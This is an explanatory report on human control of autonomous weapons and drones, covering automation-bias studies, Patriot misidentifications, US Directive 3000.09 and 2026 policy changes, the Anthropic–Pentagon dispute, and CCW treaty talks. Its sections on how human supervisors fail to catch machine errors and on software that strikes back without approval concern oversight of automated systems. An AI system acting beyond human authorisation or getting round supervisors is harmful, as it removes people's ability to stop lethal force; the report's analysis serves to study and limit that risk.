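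In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published its review. Patriots had done well against the nine ballistic missiles they engaged. But coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered the threats by roughly 4,000 to one. False detections could easily outnumber true ones, as in the example of one target among 200 objects. The board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly and that crews knew too little about the wider situation. It also found that the system's largely automatic operation, which crews had learned to trust, was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

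Training may be the hardest of these to fix. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. He thought crews who train through repetitive drills don't gain the expertise they need to overrule it.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students carried out a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to read the instruments themselves. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though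 reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same tendencies in experts, and that training and instructions did not reliably prevent them. The evidence from experts matters because students in a simulator have less at stake than soldiers and might be more careless.

In a larger test published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore lead operators to rely on AI too much.

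Accurate software makes this problem worse in one respect, because a supervisor who rarely sees an error gets little practice at catching one. In the earlier example of 500 drones with a shared flaw, the supervisor may have watched 99 faultless launches before the bad one. Airport security has a partial remedy, which is to insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. An army could do the same with the targets it shows drone operators, at least in training.

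People also sometimes disregard a machine that is right. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed the airliner was descending when the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. An operator who rejected one in ten targets at random would appear to exercise independent judgment but would be no more likely to reject a wrong target than a correct one. Random refusals can still slow an automated exchange.

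### Human control over loitering munitions

Bode and Watts examined whether automation has weakened human control over loitering munitions. They catalogued 24 models that at least 16 states had acquired, and studied how armed forces used them in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most models as needing an operator's approval. But the operator often approves a target that the system has already designated, which is a narrower decision than searching the scene and choosing one.

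They conclude that human control over particular attacks may be "more nominal than meaningful", because sensor-based targeting makes these weapons less predictable. They also worry that each new weapon that leaves the operator a little less to decide makes reduced human control seem normal, without governments ever openly debating whether it should be.

The evidence for this is indirect. The catalogue relies on open sources, and Bode and Watts say that gaps in the data fundamentally limit what anyone can know about the quality of control. Their conclusion is a reasonable judgement about what the designs make possible, but they have no figures on how often operators reject a proposed target or break off an attack, which would be the most direct test.

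Operators can also keep more control than the hardware requires, as with Anduril's Altius, so a drone's technical features don't show how much control people keep in practice. Just Security gives another example, the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition. Earlier versions could pursue a chosen target by themselves after losing the link to the operator, but operators still mostly piloted them until the final dive.

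Bode and Watts want governments to keep a human assessing each targeting decision in real time, and to publish more about how that control works, including how they train operators. Details of the training would be useful, given what the Patriot inquiries found.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and it does not define "appropriate". The United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. Just Security lists some of these circumstances, including the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail.

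A commander could therefore exercise the required judgement before launch by choosing the weapon, the area and the time limit. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, Breaking Defense quoted a statement that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The main safeguard is a senior review of each type of autonomous weapon. According to the Department of Defense text, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The reviewers check, among other things, that:

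- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area its operators intended, and otherwise stops or asks for further input;
- trained operators can understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves;
- someone will monitor changes in how and where units use it.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

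Semi-autonomous weapons don't need a senior review. That exemption could matter a great deal for automated exchanges, because the directive focuses on who selects the targets rather than who decides to retaliate. It allows such a weapon to automate the "timing of when to fire" as long as an operator keeps control over selecting the targets. Suppose an officer selects a list of enemy airfields in March, and software launches one-way attack drones at them in May in response to a radar report of a strike. On a literal reading, the system might count as semi-autonomous. Pentagon lawyers might well read the clause more narrowly, and the rules of engagement would still apply.

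Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop. The official may have been describing current practice, or counting the person who launches the weapon as in the loop. Just Security found no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but no direct statement from the Pentagon that it hasn't.

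Some of the promised monitoring may not happen. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office responsible for teaching the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, it includes tools that are not weapons, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

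### An overdue update and a new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. It also calls for military AI to be "controllable", but its definition, the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action, describes at most a person on the loop.

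A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules. The Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons have moved faster than its rules. The team setting up its planned Autonomous Warfare Command was due to send implementation guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, according to Vincent.

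The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so the public knows of it through Bloomberg's reporting, which NDTV carried. It envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and it suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

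The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. An appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. These passages are compatible only if the people monitoring the AI can stop what it has started, and the reported parts of the doctrine don't specify how much time or information those people would have. The doctrine is a vision of the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

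More automation could also help supervisors. Several targeting experts hope that software will check proposed targets against other sources, such as public maps, and flag anomalies for a person to review. If the maps were up to date, this check would give a supervisor the independent information that the Patriot crew lacked. The doctrine was approved weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school beside a naval base.

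Congress may write some of these conditions into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, manual fail-safes, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system chose its targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Such records could finally show how often operators catch errors. None of the reported requirements limits how many weapons one person may supervise. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work against an enemy that adapts, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

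### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, supplied AI to the Pentagon's classified networks. In February 2026 the company and the Pentagon fell out, partly over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force, which is more than Directive 3000.09 requires. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access "for every LAWFUL purpose" and ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Common Dreams. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October, according to a headline published alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

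The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. The government argues that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to use force, and that soldiers can't depend on a tool its supplier might switch off. Anthropic's argument concerned reliability, which a contract cannot change.

### What other governments ask for

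The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, counts three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. The differences are larger once Russia and China are included. The policies can be compared by whether each would allow a drone that selects its own target and has no radio link after launch. The last column of the table is inferred from the stated positions.

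| Government | What it asks for | Would it accept such a drone? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgement, and senior review of the weapon type | Yes, if the review approved it |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Possibly, if people set tight enough limits beforehand |
| China | Human control, and the ability to suspend the weapon at any time | Not as an "acceptable" weapon |
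| Russia | Human control in a form that each state chooses | Yes |
| Ukraine | Human verification of the target, according to its defence ministry | No |

Under Britain's 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, human involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation. The second option resembles the American approach.

China set out its position in a 2022 working paper for the CCW talks. For a weapon to be acceptable, people must be able to suspend it at any time, a condition that is stricter as written than anything in the American directive. The paper also lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can terminate them once started and that they evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, hardly any real weapon would qualify. A drone without a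 communications link would then be neither acceptable, since nobody could suspend it, nor unacceptable.

In its papers for the same talks, Russia leaves the forms of human control to each state and accepts limits on targets, area and duration as one such form. Ukraine has no comparable published policy, only the ministry's reported rule and the apparent exception in Crimea. None of these positions addresses software that decides when to strike back.

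### The military case against approving every strike

Many officers think that requiring human approval for each strike is itself dangerous. They argue that an enemy can disable this safeguard with a jammer, so an army that relies on it will lose control of its drones when the fighting is at its worst. They would rather exercise judgement before launch, when the commander has intelligence reports, legal advice and time to think. A commander who picks an area without civilians and sets a 20-minute limit may prevent more harm than an operator watching a broken video signal.

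Slow approval can also lead to deaths. If an enemy launcher fires a salvo every five minutes, a decision that takes ten minutes allows two more salvos. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth similarly told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum concerns how quickly units get equipment and does not change the rules for using it.

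These are strong arguments for automatic interception, and for letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen. They are weaker when the drone has to choose among objects that civilians also use, because the people who set its limits before launch can't anticipate every bus that might drive into the target area.

The arguments for letting drones act without human approval are weakest for the decision to strike back. A fast reply saves lives if the attacker is about to fire again, but it can't help the people the first strike has already hit. Jamming is also much less of an obstacle at that point because the drones are still on the ground, so the person who decides whether to launch them can sit next to the launcher or be connected to it by cable.

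## Proposals to limit autonomous strikes between states

A government can decide alone that a person must order every counterstrike. Persuading a rival to accept the same rule and verifying that it complies are harder. Diplomats have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Rules on how a weapon operates and arrangements between particular rivals have received less attention, although they would affect an exchange of strikes more directly.

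### Limits on how the weapon operates

In 2021 the ICRC recommended limits on the targets that autonomous weapons may attack and on the duration, area and scale of their use. The CCW's expert group listed similar measures in its 2023 report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Both sets of measures were meant mainly to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, but they would also affect an automated exchange of strikes.

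An area limit restricts automated replies by ruling out targets beyond a boundary. A 1991 agreement between India and Pakistan sets a related rule for crewed combat aircraft, which must stay at least 10 km from the other country's airspace. If both countries kept armed drones the same distance back, the two sides' drones would be at least 20 km apart, and a drone flying at 185 km/h would need more than six minutes to cover that distance. That is enough time to consult an officer by telephone, but probably not a minister.

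A time limit can apply to a drone's flight, which leaves fewer armed drones waiting over the front. It can also apply to the standing authority to reply, which would lapse on both sides a set time after the first strike unless a person renewed it. With the earlier figures of 15 minutes per round at 40 km and a reply ratio of 1.2, a one-hour limit allows four rounds and about 7 strikes on average. A six-hour limit allows 24 rounds and about 470 strikes, so a limit that seems strict may be far too long.

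Limits on target types would restrict what an autonomous weapon could strike in reply to an attack. In a working paper for the last session of the expert group, the ICRC (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". This would allow strikes on tanks but not on lorries that become targets only because of their cargo. The restriction would protect civilians, but it might do little to calm an exchange of strikes, because missile-warning radars are also military by nature. Rules meant to prevent escalation would have to explicitly prohibit autonomous strikes on these radars and on the bases of nuclear forces.

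A cap on the number of strikes has the most predictable effect of these limits. If each side may launch ten drones automatically before a person has to authorise more, the exchange can't exceed 20 automatic strikes, whatever the reply ratio. Limiting the number of drones per reply would also lower that ratio.

Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time or once it has lost its target. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines allows no more than one in 1,000 remotely laid anti-personnel mines to still work after 120 days. For loitering munitions, self-deactivation would mostly prevent a leftover drone from exploding after the fighting has stopped and restarting it, but it would not stop drones that reach their targets before they deactivate.

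| Limit | Link of the exchange it acts on | What an adversary could check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Launch of the reply | Where drones explode, but not the programmed boundary |
| Duration | Launch of the reply | How long a drone circles, if radar can follow it, but not when the authority to reply lapses |
| Target type | The rule for replying | The pattern of hits over many strikes |
| Number of strikes | Launch of the reply | How many drones arrive, but not which of them software launched |
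| Self-deactivation | Sensing of a new event | The mechanism in drones it recovers |
| Ban on automatic retaliation | The rule for replying | Almost nothing from outside |

An adversary can usually verify compliance with these limits only after the strikes, and an apparent breach may be accidental. For example, a drone that explodes outside the agreed area may have had a navigation error.

### A ban on automatic retaliation

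The most direct limit would require a person to order every strike on the other side, which would reduce the reply ratio to zero. Armies could keep their automatic interceptors, which don't strike the other side. The hard cases would be systems that fire back at the source of incoming shells or rockets, because exempting them as "defensive" would leave the systems that reply fastest outside the ban.

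A ban on automatic retaliation is almost impossible to verify, but this matters less than it would for a limit on warheads. An automated exchange requires both sides to retaliate automatically, so one country can prevent it by adopting the ban alone. If its rival cheats, the country still faces a dangerous enemy, but its own software won't retaliate automatically. At long range, the ban would also add little to the response time, because the drone's flight takes far longer than the decision to launch it.

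In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a partial precedent by affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not cover conventional drones, and neither side accepted inspections. But it shows that two rivals can state a common rule about who decides to use a weapon, even when they can't agree on how many weapons to have.

A ban on automatic retaliation would ensure only that a person has to act before the next drones are launched. A leader could still order a reckless counterstrike, and an officer could still approve whatever the software proposes.

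### An incidents agreement for machines

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships harassed each other by steering collision courses and pointing guns, and aircraft buzzed ships at low level. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required ships to keep clear of one another and banned simulated attacks. It also required three to five days' notice of activities that endangered shipping or aircraft, and officers from both navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement needed no inspectors because it did not limit how many ships either side had or how it armed them, and captains could see for themselves whether the other side was complying.

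*AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. Governments would agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave near another country's forces, mainly at sea and in the air. The most useful rule for preventing automated exchanges would probably be that an autonomous vehicle withdraws and reports when fired on, instead of shooting back.

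The comparison with 1972 is limited because neither navy wanted a collision, whereas an army launches a loitering munition to hit something. An incidents agreement therefore suits patrol boats and surveillance drones in peacetime much better than kamikaze drones in wartime, though it could still prevent the kind of shooting that starts a war.

### Hotlines, notice, marking and pauses

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. India admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan asked why India hadn't used the military hotline immediately. Pakistan did not strike back, but if it had had a standing rule to retaliate automatically, its counterstrike could have landed two days before India's explanation.

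Advance notice would not have helped in this case, because nobody knew the launch was coming. A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead, but it doesn't cover cruise missiles or drones. Extending it to large drone exercises near the border would be a modest step that would make some false alarms less likely.

A hotline helps with attribution by letting the owner of a stray drone explain before the other side decides how to respond. To interrupt an automated exchange over 40 km, someone with authority would have to answer within about 15 minutes. The Indian and Pakistani generals needed more than six hours in May 2025. The owner must also know what its drone did, which may be difficult if the drone had no communications link and the evidence is in the other country.

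In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Its terms don't appear to be public. "AI incident" could cover an armed drone with faulty software, or only events such as an AI system breaking into foreign computers. Until one of the governments clarifies what the term covers, there is no good reason to count the channel as a safeguard against drone strikes.

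States could mark autonomous vehicles, for instance with a light or radio signal, to show other forces that they are autonomous. Such signals are practical for a patrol boat but not for a kamikaze drone, whose owner wants it to arrive unseen. Markings inside the drone's airframe would be more realistic. If the drone that crashed in Estonia in August 2025 had carried a readable serial number registered with a neutral office, investigators could have identified its owner sooner. But an enemy that wanted to provoke a war could forge such a number, so a government would be unwise to rely on it alone.

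Two rivals could also agree on pauses. For example, after ten strikes in an hour, both would switch off automatic replies for three hours. Each side would have to count strikes for itself, because the two would have no shared computer to enforce the pause, like the one that halted trading in Chicago in 2010. That invites disputes like the one over the Russian and Ukrainian halt to strikes on energy sites in March 2025. The advantage of a pause over limits on software is that both sides can see whether strikes have stopped. The pause would have to outlast any drone flights already under way and then leave time for talks.

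### What the governments want from a treaty

Counts of states that want a treaty differ because they measure different things. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that 40 countries had called for new international law by 2021. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said by August 2026 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, and 66 of these belonged to the CCW. LB.ua, citing *The Guardian*, reported in November that more than 100 states favoured a treaty.

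The ICRC and most of these states want a "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC would ban those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. Supporters disagree somewhat on the treaty's legal form. When delegates met in September to prepare the CCW's five-yearly review conference, Brazil asked for a legally binding protocol, while Switzerland and Norway would accept a mixture of binding rules and guidelines. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript, records that debate.

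The United States prefers something closer to guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs how states fight. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the US position had hardened over the previous six months (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). At the September meeting, the American delegate praised the agreed text, asked for more work on how existing rules apply, and suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they implement those rules, which the delegate called a confidence-building measure. Such exchanges would require little of states and might be useful between rivals, if rivals took part.

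Other governments put their positions to the same meeting as follows:

- **Russia** sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It thinks autonomous weapons could reduce harm under humanitarian law, and still wants each state to choose its own form of human control. In 2023 it had also opposed any moratorium, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).
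- **China** supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. Human Rights Watch's 2021 list counts it as supporting a ban "on use only", which would leave states free to develop the weapons.
- **India** wanted the expert group to keep deliberating, with enough time and without "stigmatization" of the technology. It opposes parallel rules made elsewhere.
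- **Israel** considers the CCW the right forum and stressed that the agreed text does not prejudge what should come of it.

Ukraine did not speak in that debate. According to LB.ua's account of a Guardian report, it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, but this falls short of a stated policy. Ukraine has reportedly used an unsupervised drone in Crimea, so it would have to decide what a protocol should permit.

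Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, was blunter than most states. In the expert group's closing session, its delegate rejected any binding instrument and any duty to share source code or training data, according to another UN transcript.

### The text of September 2026

The mandate of the expert group (the GGE on LAWS) was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a working text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions from December 2025 and June 2026, two draft reports and the final report. According to the December version, nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so any delegation could reopen any paragraph, even on the last day.

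The group adopted the report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called it a positive signal at a time of deep geopolitical divisions. By the chair's account, the text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that humanitarian law applies to them and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that their use is lawful. It also lists accountability measures and ways to reduce risks. The ways to reduce risks rest on a requirement that users can understand the weapon's likely effects.

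Several delegations then described what had gone missing:

- Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba regretted the loss of references to weapons being reliable and predictable, and to their use being traceable.
- Norway missed a requirement that a human authorise material changes to the mission or the targets.
- Ireland missed a role for ethical perspectives and legal reviews of weapons after modification.
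- The ICRC missed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those directed at people.

Norway's missing requirement would have mattered most for an automated exchange, because it would have made it harder for software to expand its own target list after strikes began.

*The Washington Post* attributed the cuts to the United States and Russia, citing three sources and documents it had seen. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays the Post's account that the two delegations, with about ten lawyers each, worked on the draft behind closed doors for some 15 hours. It also reports the deletion of a provision requiring people to verify targets identified by AI. Austria's delegate said publicly only that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

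The American delegate gave a milder explanation, saying that the group had run out of time to agree on reviews of modified weapons and on the details of how existing rules apply. Both accounts may be accurate, since a delegation that proposes changes on the last night leaves less time to reach agreement.

Delegates disagree about how much of the two-tier structure survived. France found "clear prohibitions" in the report, Brazil thought the final version had diluted them, and Cuba complained that they had been removed. The most likely explanation is that the text repeats prohibitions that already bind states and adds none specific to autonomous weapons. This fits the ICRC's complaint that the report restates general rules when developers and users need operational guidance, and Türkiye's statement that the paragraphs that use "must" reflect existing obligations.

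### The resolution and the review conference

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, took the next step in October. The ICRC says 163 states there backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to A News. A similar resolution had passed in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, Stop Killer Robots reported. Such resolutions are not binding, so voting for one commits a government to less than signing a treaty would.

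Campaigners wanted the review conference to turn this support into a mandate. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch and other groups published four days before the conference opened, asked for one year of negotiations on a new protocol. The Associated Press's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reported that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations.

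The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished in the early hours of the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The expert group may recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

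The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The outcome goes further than the September report, which left open what the group would do next. It also resembles the United States' request at the preparatory meeting for several more years of detailed work with no commitment to a binding result. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any state will be able to block binding rules in 2028, as it could in 2026.

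### Whether the text deals with escalation

The September text is about humanitarian law. As the chair described it, the text requires human judgement to comply with the law that applies in armed conflict, and none of the elements he listed concerns one state's strike setting off another's. The text has this focus because states created its forum, the CCW, to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or can't distinguish civilians.

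An exchange can escalate even if every strike complies with that law. If each side's drones destroy only radars and launchers, with no civilians nearby, the tenth round may be as lawful as the first under the rules on targeting. A separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all, and it permits self-defence only when the force is necessary and proportionate. A system following a standing order to launch three drones for every one received can hardly assess whether its response meets those conditions. The elements, as the chair summarised them, do not address this.

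The characterisation would probably miss some automated exchanges as well. It is broad in one respect, since the chair recorded that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. But like the Pentagon's directive, it treats a "specific group of targets" chosen by people differently from a whole category, so software that launches one-way attack drones at an officer's list of airfields seems to be exempt here too. Military lawyers might argue that the whole chain from sensor to drone is one system, and the wording about combinations of weapons and other components gives that argument some support.

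Türkiye's delegate came closest to addressing automatic retaliation. Türkiye understands one paragraph of the text as not ruling out autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection could mean evading a missile or firing back. Governments worried about escalation could ask for the term to be defined during the next two years.

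The General Assembly has addressed escalation more directly. Its 2024 resolution listed miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots noted. The 2025 resolution, quoted in Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), repeated the concern. In the same session, the First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The vote was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, however, and the forum that could write binding rules has concentrated on civilians.

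### Checking software

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be much harder to verify than one on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz cite the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads, and experts from both countries could check the readings against a physical standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nothing comparable exists for AI, because methods for examining the inside of a neural network have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

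Limits on autonomous drones would be hard to verify even before inspectors tried to examine a neural network. A software update may allow a drone that needed an operator's approval to choose its own targets, with no change to the airframe, so an inspection could be out of date within a day. Few armies would show an enemy their targeting code anyway, since it would help the enemy design decoys.

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested checking records of attacks instead. Each drone's control system would store data from every attack, including the operator's command. The owner would send a treaty organisation only a digital fingerprint of the file, which reveals nothing about its contents but would expose later tampering. If somebody questioned an attack, the owner would open the file and the organisation would compare it with the fingerprint.

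This proposal avoids handing over source code. It would show that a person gave a command, but not that the person had time to think. It would also depend on the owner sending fingerprints for all its attacks during a war. The records could be very valuable in a single disputed incident, such as a stray drone or a strike that a government calls a malfunction, because the owner would have a reason to produce them.

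States have often accepted rules they couldn't verify. Neither the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons nor the Biological Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, and the Soviet Union violated the latter on a huge scale. Lack of verification is a good reason not to rely on a treaty when one breach would be disastrous. It is a weaker objection to rules that a country would benefit from keeping whatever its rival does, and a ban on automatic retaliation is arguably such a rule.

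### States that stay out

Singapore's delegate argued against haste, saying that a binding instrument, which many would regard as the gold standard, would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities didn't join. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving them out of the CCW would deepen divisions.

Supporters of a treaty have two ways around the consensus rule. One is Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can require a conference to consider a new protocol. Panama raised the possibility of using it. That would take 65 of the 128 parties, and Stop Killer Robots had counted 66 that were ready to negotiate, though some of them may not be willing to overrule Washington and Moscow. The conference would also have to adopt the protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so opponents could attend and block it.

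The alternative, which Human Rights Watch recommended in 2021, is a treaty outside the CCW, like the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly could also start negotiations or adopt a text by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. If about 163 states voted the same way again, opponents could not block either step.

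A treaty limiting autonomous drones would likely face the same problems as the landmine treaty. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, though it probably made landmines less acceptable even to some states that stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, moved to leave it. They feared an invasion and decided that giving up landmines was too dangerous. Countries with similar fears might decide the same about autonomous drones.

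A treaty without the main producers would protect civilians much less than hoped. Whether it could prevent automated exchanges would depend on which countries joined, because an exchange requires both sides to retaliate automatically. A ban on automatic retaliation would achieve little between China and the United States if neither signed. Between India and Pakistan, one country's signature could be enough, and Pakistan was on the 2021 list of countries calling for new law. Ukraine's signature could likewise prevent an automated exchange with Russia. But a country at war would be giving up an option that its enemy keeps, and its generals would want something in return.
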